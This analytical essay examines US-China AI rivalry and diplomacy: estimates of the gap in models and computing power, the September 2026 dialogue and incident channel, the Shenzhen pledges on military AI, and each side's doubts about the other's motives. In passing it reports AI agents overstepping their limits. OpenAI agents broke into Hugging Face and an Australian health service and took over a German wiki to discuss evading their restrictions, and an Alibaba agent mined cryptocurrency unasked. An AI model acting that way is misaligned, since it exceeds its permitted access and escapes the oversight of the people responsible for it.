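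Xue's argument doesn't rule out danger. If companies from other countries joined, there would be more competitors, which usually increases the risk in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Companies competing to release products first can also cut precautions without any government telling them to.

A better argument is that China is pursuing a different goal. Beijing's "AI Plus" plan does not mention AGI and aims to put AI to use across the economy. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University said that China was taking its own path in efficiency, open-source development and industrial applications. Another expert, writing in ChinaFile, objected to the idea of a single race because facial recognition, drug discovery and chatbots are different technologies in which different countries lead. The same expert thought the two countries were racing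 most genuinely in military uses, most of which do not exist yet.

American officials, by contrast, talk openly of a race. The full title of the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan begins "Winning the Race". The plan directs CAISI to assess international AI competition, and NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, describes the centre as part of its effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". Before the Capitol panel, Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

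China has competitive goals too. In 2017 the State Council set a goal of making it the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, said that the winners in cybersecurity would be those who took the lead in using agents and computing power to build new attack and defence systems. ChinaFile published the view that every Chinese laboratory began pursuing coding ability after Anthropic described it as the key to self-improving AI. If that is right, Chinese companies are pursuing more than factory software, regardless of the government's plan.

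Spending suggests that the two countries are competing, though on very different scales. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in Stanford University's latest annual count, reported by Caixin Global (2026). Private investment is a poor basis for comparison with China because the state pays for much of the work there. Data centre capacity is easier to compare. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) put the capacity of data centres of all kinds at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China. DeepSeek is planning a one-gigawatt data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to the trade news site Forkast. A company could use such a site to train a frontier model or to serve millions of users, so its size alone isn't enough to establish its purpose.

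The evidence shows that companies are racing to build better models and that governments want their own companies to win. It doesn't show that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence. But in the two-country example, a race can start without both governments wanting one. If American officials thought China was only 50% likely to hold back, they would race, and Chinese officials could then cite the American race as a reason for their own. So the story of a race could help cause one, which is a stronger reason for Xue's first piece of advice, to change the story, than the argument he gives.

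### How far behind are Chinese models?

Recent estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models range from almost nothing to about eight months. Stanford put it at 2.7% in April 2026, according to Caixin Global. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, although DeepSeek's own results implied about two. By October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3%, down from 9% in May, according to China Daily, while Zhang put it at two to three months.

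The estimates disagree partly because percentages and months measure different things. When most models get nearly everything right on a test, a large difference in ability can change the scores only slightly. On a public set of difficult science questions, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On an unpublished programming test that CAISI built, they scored 44% and 78%. Across all its tests, CAISI's estimates imply that GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

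The unpublished test is the better evidence, since developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen. But CAISI had tested only one new Chinese model, and Kimi K3 came out in July. Axios reported that it beat the leading American models at designing web pages in a comparison based on users' votes. The British and American institutes found it much weaker at cyberattacks. How Chinese models compare with American ones therefore depends on the skill in question.

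Longer records support a gap of several months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14, and that every model at the frontier in that period was American. The British institute estimated that open models of any nationality were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the Chinese lag could reach nine months.

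None of these estimates covers models that companies have not released publicly. Mythos was at first available only to selected organisations, so a comparison of public releases would have left it out. If American companies hold back more of their best models than Chinese companies do, the real gap is larger than estimated.

### A wider gap in computing power

The gap in computing power is much larger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit of comparison. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on the buildings' roofs in satellite images, estimated how much power the buildings could use, and calculated how many Huawei chips they could hold. The world's largest site, SpaceX's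 Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

The method gives a wide range, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top figure is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye also searched China's main data centre regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

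China's Horinger data centre is now about as powerful as the world's largest AI data centre was in August 2024, so by this measure China is two years behind. Chip production suggests it won't catch up soon. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia. One reason is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

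These figures exaggerate the difference in what the two countries can use, because Chinese companies also have Nvidia chips and rent computing power abroad. They have also learned to get more out of the computing power they have. This helps to explain how China can be two years behind in its largest data centres but only months behind in its models. But computing power also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. If AI does more of the research that improves AI, the country with more chips could run more copies to do that research, and the gap between the two countries' models could grow.

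### Why the size of the gap matters

A country can delay a model for six months to make it safer and still be first if it is eight months ahead, but not if it is two months ahead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader likewise takes more precautions when its lead is larger. Some Americans therefore want to keep China far behind for the sake of safety. But a lead helps only if the leader uses it to take precautions, and American companies that compete with one another may be unwilling to wait even if China is far behind.

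A large lead may also make the follower more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind made more unsafe choices. The race was short and artificial, and the finding came from an unplanned exploratory analysis. Each player also bore only its own risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about disasters that hurt everyone. In *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), Brundage and Werner argue that Chinese leaders might cut corners on safety or even go to war if they came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule.

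The gap also affects which limits each country would accept. If a treaty capped every data centre at the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips, American officials would see it as restricting only their side, because Colossus 2 is already more than twice that size while Horinger could grow sixfold. If the treaty instead banned all expansion, Horinger would stay at 7% of the size of Colossus 2, and Chinese officials would suspect that the purpose was to keep China in second place.

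A pause in training would lead to the same argument. If both countries stopped for six months, the leader would keep its lead, so the follower might refuse. If only the leader stopped, the follower could catch up, and by Zhang's estimate of the gap it would overtake the leader. Brundage and Werner think that the United States can delay China's progress but not prevent it from building very powerful AI. If they are right, American negotiators have more to offer now, while they still have a lead to trade, than they will later.

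## What have Beijing and Washington proposed and agreed?

By early December 2026, neither government had publicly offered the other a cap on data centres, a pause in training or any other limit on how powerful its AI may become. Their agreements are narrower, and none is a treaty. Both say that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and they have promised to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. American officials say the two sides also agreed at a meeting that humans must be involved in major military decisions, but the official Chinese summary of that meeting doesn't mention this.

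| Meeting | Result on AI | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange of views | Separate statements |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching passages in separate summaries |
| Busan, October 2025 | AI named as a possible field of cooperation | Remark by Xi in the Chinese summary |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to hold talks | Nothing signed |
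| New York, 20 September 2026 | First formal AI talks of Trump's second term | Remarks to the press |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | Separate announcements |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" and a pledge on military AI, according to the American side | Interviews |

### From Geneva to Busan

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. In Geneva on 14 May 2024, officials from the White House and the State Department met a delegation led by the Chinese foreign ministry. They issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said that they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments discussed a second round but did not hold one while Biden was president.

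At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their summaries of the meeting. The promise was easy to make because neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war, and the United States already had a policy of keeping humans in charge of such decisions. But it left out a good deal, including AI systems that analyse the radar data used to warn a president of incoming missiles. If the warning were false, a president with ten minutes to act on it would still formally be in control. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to check whether it is keeping the promise.

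Biden left office two months later. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, mainly to settle a truce over tariffs and rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need. According to the Chinese summary, Xi named AI, telecom fraud and infectious diseases among the promising areas for cooperation. No formal talks on AI followed for nearly eleven months.

### Why did the talks resume?

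In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at hacking. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. They signed nothing on AI, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

Mythos gave both governments a practical reason to talk. Chinese banks and power companies run much of the same software as American ones, so Chinese officials had to worry about an American model that could find flaws in that software. American officials could expect Chinese developers to build a similar model within a year and perhaps publish its weights.

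In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. By September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had named agents that escape control among the main risks on which the two countries wanted a common understanding, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

The evidence that these events led the governments to resume talks is circumstantial, consisting only of the timing and the agenda. Xinhua's summaries of the September and November summits mention neither Mythos nor the break-in. Trump and Xi also had other reasons to meet. They had planned four meetings for 2026, their officials needed results to announce at each one, and a promise to talk about AI is easier to make than a tariff cut. The planned meetings probably made the talks possible, and the incidents probably led them to cover runaway agents and emergency alerts.

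### New York and Washington

According to the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, two people familiar with the preparations told Reuters in early September that the governments were planning talks on AI safety risks for the middle of the month, with Bessent leading the American side. Asked to confirm this, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that the two sides were in contact about AI.

On 20 September Bessent met He Lifeng, the vice premier who leads China's trade negotiations, in New York. Bessent called the meeting successful and said they had agreed to meet again, but gave no further details, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) reported that the officials had discussed a communication channel for AI concerns.

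Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only under that mechanism, since the two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva, led by diplomats and security officials. In New York, AI was one item in a round of trade talks that also dealt with tariff cuts and a new trade council.

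Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September, during a state visit to the United States. According to Xinhua's summary of the talks, Xi said the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He said they could continue their dialogue on AI, work together to prevent its malicious use, and keep it under human control. In the same summary, Trump says that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it.

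Trump sounded less keen in public. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) contrasted his words with his officials' work. Trump may see no contradiction, because a dialogue doesn't oblige American companies to do anything.

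The agreement itself is very short. Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives it in two sentences, which contain three commitments:

- The two countries will establish a dialogue on AI "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits".
- They will hold the next round in November.
- They will establish "a communication channel for AI-related incidents".

This wording doesn't commit either government to reduce a risk, or even to report an incident. The governments also announced the agreement separately. The American version appeared in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a format administrations use to advertise their achievements.

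The White House calls the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese foreign ministry calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean that the governments have agreed to discuss the machines that Zeng Yi wants to prohibit. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Whether or not Xi agreed, his officials haven't adopted it. In Xinhua's summary of the November summit, Trump uses the term but Xi still speaks of artificial intelligence.

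This could cause confusion if the governments later agreed on a rule for "super intelligence". American officials might apply it to every chatbot, while Chinese officials might apply it only to a technology that doesn't exist yet.

### What the incident channel lacks

Bessent has described the channel as a direct way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reports that the governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche, who compared the channel to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He argued that without shared criteria, one country could mistake the other's technical accident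 for an attack.

In June 2026, during internal training and testing, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the channel had existed, whether Washington should have told Beijing would have depended on the definition. A definition based on damage to the other country would exclude the case, because the damage was small and the victim was Australian, but one based on behaviour would include it, because the model had entered a system without permission. The behavioural definition is better for preventing loss of control, since it would let each country learn from near misses, but it would also produce many more reports and reveal more about each country's models.

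The channel also connects governments, which can't pass on incidents inside companies unless the companies tell them. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, but the reports go to a state office, not Washington. In China, companies have only TC260's advisory guidelines on reporting incidents.

Sending a warning could also hurt the country that sends it. If an agent built by a Chinese company escaped from a test and started attacking American hospitals, Beijing could promptly tell the hospitals which model was responsible and how to recognise its traffic. But Beijing would also be admitting that a Chinese company was at fault, and the American government might respond with sanctions. Unless the two countries agree in advance on how they may use such warnings, Chinese officials will be tempted to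 wait until they are certain, and by then the warning will be much less useful. American officials would have the same temptation if the agent came from OpenAI.

Chinese officials seem to know about these gaps. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly, "What will the US and China discuss in their November AI dialogue?") reported in early October that the negotiators had been short of time in September and had left the specific issues for November. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, so its article is a reasonable guide to what Beijing wanted the public to expect. It named three topics:

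- **Risk grades.** The two sides would discuss what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to serious loss of control.
- **Reporting rules.** They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a country doesn't comply.
- **Wider participation.** China would take a full part in discussions of AI, and more countries would have a say.

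The second topic is the most ambitious, because a penalty for failing to report would make reporting through the channel an obligation. Yuyuan Tantian also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought his state could try out arrangements with China while the federal government moved more slowly.

Bessent gave a different list in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the September agreement listed neither subject. The two lists are compatible, though, because countries that test for the same dangerous behaviour would find it easier to agree on which incidents to report.

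### Did the November round take place?

There appears to be no public report of a separate November round, so nobody outside the two governments can say whether it happened.

The governments had been vague about the dialogue from the start. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when it would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman referred him to "the competent department" without naming it, Beijing Daily reported. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 10 November that the two sides had held conversations "at a technical level" and heard each other's views, but that he had nothing to announce. IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) quotes him calling the matter "a work in progress". A week later, with the Shenzhen summit about to begin, neither government had announced a separate date for the dialogue.

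Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's summary of the meeting includes one sentence on AI risk from Xi, who said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The summary doesn't mention the dialogue or the incident channel. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. The plan could include AI, but the summary doesn't give its contents.

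The governments may regard the summit itself as the November round. According to Sing Tao Daily, Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks and incident reporting. In his November speech, he said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He Lifeng and Bessent had led the New York talks, and they could easily have met at the summit, which He Lifeng attended and Bessent travelled to. But five days after the summit, Caixin's caption to a commentary by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the dialogue as due in November.

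The way trade talks were reported suggests that there was no separate round of AI talks. The trade council the two countries agreed on in May held its first meeting on 13 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). If Bessent and He had also held a formal session on AI, both governments would have had good reason to announce it. They might have kept a difficult meeting quiet, but Rubio had talked openly about inconclusive meetings only nine days earlier.

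### What Trump and Bessent announced

Trump told NBC on 19 November that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails". According to BigGo Finance, he added that they hadn't discussed what this meant. On the same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Undefined guardrails are compatible with almost any policy, so this is a change of tone rather than an agreement.

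Bessent's announcement was more specific. After returning from Shenzhen, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports two versions of his statement, one that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

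The two versions would have very different effects in a war. Under the first, a drone could not choose its own target without a person taking part in the decision. Under the second, a general could order an offensive and then let thousands of drones choose their targets, because a human had launched the operation. Neither version defines "involved", which could include an officer who approves a list of a hundred targets in two minutes and hardly makes a decision about any of them.

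Bessent's account of the pledge is also the only official one. Xinhua's summary includes Xi's general sentence about human control but doesn't mention the military, so Beijing could deny that it ever accepted Bessent's version. At the end of November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons was narrower, but both governments published it, so each could hold the other to the same words.

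The next chance to settle any of this is in mid-December, when Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

### China's offer to everyone else

China's proposals for the world are much more detailed than its agreements with the United States. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. It calls for AI to remain under human control and for governments to test AI systems and grade them by risk. It also says that every country has an equal right to develop AI, supports discussion of an international AI institution within the United Nations, and opposes exclusive blocs that hold other countries back. The last point was aimed at American export controls, which Washington had tightened the day before Xi's announcement.

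In July 2025 China published a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan covering computing infrastructure, open-source development, data, energy use, standards, safety and help for developing countries. Premier Li Qiang presented it in Shanghai and proposed a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Chinese officials said WAICO was meant to promote cooperation on innovation, narrow the gap between countries with and without AI, and coordinate rules and standards.

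WAICO was founded in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 members, not including the United States. China presents WAICO as a supplement to the UN, which it insists should be the main channel for governing AI. But China proposed WAICO and hosts it, and with fewer members at the table, China has more influence there than among the UN's 193 governments.

WAICO may well be useful to its poorer members, which can get training, cheap models and technical advice from it and may find these more valuable than a discussion of superintelligence. It offers less to people worried about losing control of AI, because its three purposes don't include inspecting laboratories or testing frontier models. Without the United States as a member, it would also have no access to the most capable models.

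Xi himself has also spoken about loss of control. MIRI counts his July 2026 speech among the promising signals from Beijing. In it, he listed the safeguards that TC260 later repeated. He had given nearly the same list to the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, in April 2025, and the demand for human control goes back to the 2023 initiative.

Xi had already spoken about human control of AI, but in 2026 he began raising it with Trump, in Washington in September and again in Shenzhen in November. This suggests that he wants it to be a regular subject between the two governments. He has not said publicly which systems would be too dangerous to build, or who would stop a Chinese company from building one.

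### Why Washington rejects global governance

Under Biden, the United States took part in this kind of diplomacy. It signed the declaration at Bletchley Park, as China did, and in March 2024 it led the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI. Trump reversed course. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and the United States declined to sign a closing statement that China signed. That September, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that his government totally rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. In February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries to vote against the proposed members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Xue Lan later listed among the world's joint efforts.

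The administration's 2025 AI plan objects that many international proposals would burden companies with regulation, that others promote cultural values which Americans don't share, and that Chinese companies have used standards bodies to shape the rules for surveillance technology. It recommends selling complete packages of American chips, models and software to friendly countries, so that they build on American technology instead of Chinese.

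The complaint about burdens is a fair objection to a world regulator that could delay American products, but a poor one to a scientific panel, which can only publish reports. The worry about Chinese influence is more serious, but staying away may increase that influence, since the countries that attend will write the rules without American help. American officials could answer that joining would lend authority to rules they expect to dislike. The strength of that argument depends on whether other governments would follow the rules anyway, and many developing countries probably will if the rules come with cheap Chinese models.

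The United States is still willing to discuss AI in larger groups. Rubio said in November that he expected leaders to discuss it at both the Asia-Pacific summit and the G20. The administration objects to international bodies with authority over AI, and summit discussions don't give anyone that authority.

### Can the two programmes coexist?

So far the two programmes have coexisted fairly easily, because a bilateral channel and a world organisation serve different purposes. On 28 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance and that China was also willing to stay in touch with the United States through their dialogue, according to a Xinhua report. There is an encouraging precedent from 2024, when China co-sponsored the American resolution at the General Assembly and, a few months later, the United States co-sponsored a Chinese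 one about helping developing countries to use AI. Both resolutions were general and non-binding, which made them easy to support.

The two governments may first disagree over wider participation, the third topic on Yuyuan Tantian's list. American officials have little reason to object if China only wants to tell other countries what the dialogue has discussed, but they will almost certainly refuse if it wants to bring the incident channel into WAICO or the UN. The Australian case shows that other countries have a legitimate interest in the channel. The two governments could meet that interest without a new institution by promising to warn any country that an incident affects.

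The programmes also compete for customers. A government in Africa or South-East Asia might join WAICO for the training, buy an American package for its ministries, and then have to follow two sets of technical standards. Countries already manage this nuisance with phones, cars and medicines. It would matter more for safety if each set of standards accepted tests that the other didn't, because developers could then choose the easier test.

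A binding limit on frontier AI would be much harder to fit into both programmes. China would probably want the limit to come from the UN or another multilateral body, so that it didn't look like a rule imposed by Washington, but the Trump administration rejects the authority of any such body. The two countries could avoid this dispute by signing a bilateral treaty, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear missiles. Because they lead the world in AI, the treaty would cover most frontier systems. But it would not bind companies in other countries, and open-weight models could help them catch up while the two leaders held back.

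## Why does each side doubt the other's motives?

A binding limit would be easier to negotiate if each government believed the other's fear of AI was sincere. But many American politicians suspect that Chinese scholars talk about safety to slow the United States down, and many Chinese officials suspect that Americans talk about it to keep China behind. Both suspicions have some basis, but people on both sides exaggerate them beyond what the evidence supports.

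### The American case

Critics attacked the Capitol panel before it began. Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", Responsible Statecraft reported. According to Fox News, Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, complained that China was shutting American companies out of its AI industry while Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table". He cited Manus, an AI startup whose founders had moved to Singapore. Beijing had blocked Manus's $2 billion sale to Meta and stopped the founders from leaving China during the review.

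According to Pekingnology, The Washington Post then ran an editorial titled "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous", which noted that Zeng Yi and Xue Lan had argued for involving the United Nations. In a Wall Street Journal column excerpted in Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing*, Jack Butler wrote that Henry Wallace, a former American vice president, had let the Soviets fool him.

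The serious argument behind the ridicule is that an American slowdown "would not be reciprocated", as the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can't and won't stop AI development, and that's good* puts it. This could be true even if Zeng is sincere. American voters, courts and legislators can force American companies to stop building, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership can do the same in China. Sanders, for example, has introduced a bill to ban new data centres until Congress regulates AI. A sincere warning from Zeng could therefore change policy in Washington but not in Beijing, and a Chinese government that wanted to slow American AI would have reason to let him give it.

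The *Washington Examiner* article "The US-China AI war heats up" goes further and suggests that China is stoking opposition to American data centres. Beijing may well amplify the protests, but Americans living near data centres have their own reasons to object, such as higher electricity bills.

Americans also worry about what China gains from talking. American officials allege that China sends spies to Track II meetings, unofficial talks between scholars and former officials, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Whoever writes the rules for AI may also gain a lot of power. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who helped lead the American delegation in Geneva and later joined Anthropic, told a Senate committee that the leading country in AI would shape the global order of this century. Someone who believes this would see a proposal to write the rules at the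 UN, where China has many friends, as a bid for influence.

Finally, Chinese scholars who advise the state can't say everything they think. Logogram considers most of their warnings sincere but accepts that prudent people in China avoid contradicting the Party, and that some prominent figures repeat messages they were told to promote. The problem is worse in official talks. In *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, Seth Center, who led the American side in the 2024 talks while at the State Department, calls China's approach to diplomacy "heavily 'scripted'". When Sanders asked how China regulates AI, Xue conceded only that the system had "weaknesses and problems here and there". He may believe that, but an American listener can't know what he would have said in private.

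Sanders replied that competition didn't rule out cooperation on safety. In a statement on 11 May, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he cited Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who negotiated nuclear arms control during the Cold War. This is a good answer to the charge of naivety, because Reagan and Gorbachev didn't rely on trust. Their 1987 missile treaty let each side inspect the other's bases. But the treaty bound both countries, whereas Sanders's bill would halt construction only in the United States.

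By September, Bessent was himself discussing AI with a Chinese vice premier. He could fairly distinguish American officials bargaining for their country from Chinese scholars advising Congress. But that distinction makes his objection about who is speaking, which has little bearing on whether the Chinese fear of AI is real.

### The Chinese case

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made the milder version of the Chinese case just before Trump's visit in May. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), she wrote that the language of "winning the AI race" now dominated many policy discussions in Washington, and she warned against treating every AI governance question as a matter of "technological containment".

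Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was harsher in a September 2026 essay for the internet regulator's magazine. He accused unnamed countries, meaning above all the United States, of invoking national security to blacklist companies, restrict exports, monopolise standards and keep their models closed.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American company Anthropic, gave Chinese officials a good example in an essay published the day before. He called for a global slowdown in AI but also for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, because he said a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". The Global Times called this a "Cold War playbook" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering would only disrupt global governance (Xinhua, 2026, *Fear-mongering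 will only disrupt process of global AI governance*).

They had a point, because Amodei's terms would require Chinese companies to slow down while they were behind and had fewer chips, whereas American companies would slow down while ahead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American organisation, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. Trump was even less reassuring to Beijing when he dismissed the call for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

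Chinese officials can also point out that the most alarming incidents of 2026 were American. In *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), Imran Khalid describes how OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned German wiki and posted about 18,000 messages, many about getting around the agents' restrictions. He notes that no Chinese model, laboratory or engineer was involved in this or in the break-in at Hugging Face. A Chinese official might ask why Chinese companies should accept limits because of accidents at OpenAI.

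Chinese officials may also suspect that Western governments want China to sign agreements but don't want its expertise. China signed the declaration at Britain's Bletchley Park summit, but a year later it did not attend the first meeting of the network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco, perhaps only because it had no institute ready to send.

American promises also may not outlast the president who makes them. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office. In 2018 he had abandoned the Iran nuclear deal, which China and the United States had both joined in 2015. A Chinese negotiator who offered something lasting, such as access to a laboratory, might get in return a promise that held only until Trump left office in January 2029.

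The claim that safety is a pretext for containment is nonetheless too broad. Sanders's moratorium and California's incident-reporting law would mainly burden American companies, so they are unlikely to be excuses for holding China back. The suspicion fits proposals like Amodei's much better, because they combine a slowdown with export controls. But Amodei also asked his own company to slow down, so even he may be afraid of both AI and China.

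### Is Chinese concern staged?

Many of the Chinese experts' warnings, including Xue's in People's Daily, were addressed to Chinese audiences. The experts would have had little reason to do this if the warnings were just propaganda for foreigners, as Logogram also argues.

Government bodies have also warned the Chinese public. On 1 September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration named five kinds of AI risk, according to 中新网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Two weeks later the same news site published a Ministry of State Security account of how AI had "hijacked" a website and built an "underground forum", apparently the story of the German wiki. The account is weaker evidence than it looks that the ministry fears losing control of AI, because a story about out-of-control American agents is useful to the ministry either way.

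Warnings that embarrass Chinese companies or inconvenience Chinese users are more convincing, because they do little for China's prestige. *Deep mutual distrust* gives two examples. Alibaba revealed that one of its coding agents had started mining cryptocurrency without being asked. In March 2026, the government banned state workers from using a popular agent, though it was worried about leaked data.

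Standards work is also hard to dismiss as mere show. The committee TC260 may have had foreign readers in mind when it published the first version of its safety framework in English as well as Chinese. But few foreigners will ever read the 16 proposed standards that its AI working group was discussing in May. These take up engineers' time, bring little diplomatic recognition, and could eventually cost Chinese companies money. This is good evidence that China takes AI *anquan* seriously, but weaker evidence that it fears loss of control, since none of the committee's six priorities for the year is specifically about catastrophe.

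Still, scholars who warn about AI do gain international attention, and China gets to present itself to developing countries as the responsible power. American scientists who warn about AI get invitations too, and a motive to give a warning doesn't make it false. Logogram thinks that Zhou Bowen, at least, backs up his words, because his laboratory in Shanghai does a large share of China's best safety research.

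Chen's essay suggests that the government is sincerely worried about AI, rather than putting on a show, but that its worries overlap only partly with Zeng's. He lists six dangers: threats to political security, cyberattacks, espionage, foreign technological monopolies, disruption of social governance and changes in warfare. Loss of control is not on the list. An internet regulator did warn of "extreme loss of control" that same month, so some people in the government do fear it. But Chen, the minister responsible for state security, seems to worry more about what hostile people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself.

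### What would tell sincere concern from strategic concern?

Speeches are poor evidence of sincerity because a government that was only pretending to worry would give them too. An action is better evidence the more likely a worried government is to take it, compared with one that is pretending. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing is sincerely worried about losing control of AI. Using invented but reasonable probabilities, we can estimate how three observations would change that figure.

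| Observation | Chance if sincere | Chance if pretending | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese speech on AI risk at the UN | 90% | 80% | 33% |
| Beijing holds back a profitable model that failed a loss-of-control test | 30% | 3% | 81% |
| Beijing has not held back any such model | 70% | 97% | 24% |

A speech by Xi about AI safety is very weak evidence of Beijing's good faith, while a decision to give up something valuable for safety would be strong evidence. The absence of such a decision counts only slightly against Beijing, because even a worried government might not act. Americans therefore read too much into the evidence when they treat a speech as proof of good faith or a lack of Chinese restraint as proof of bad faith.

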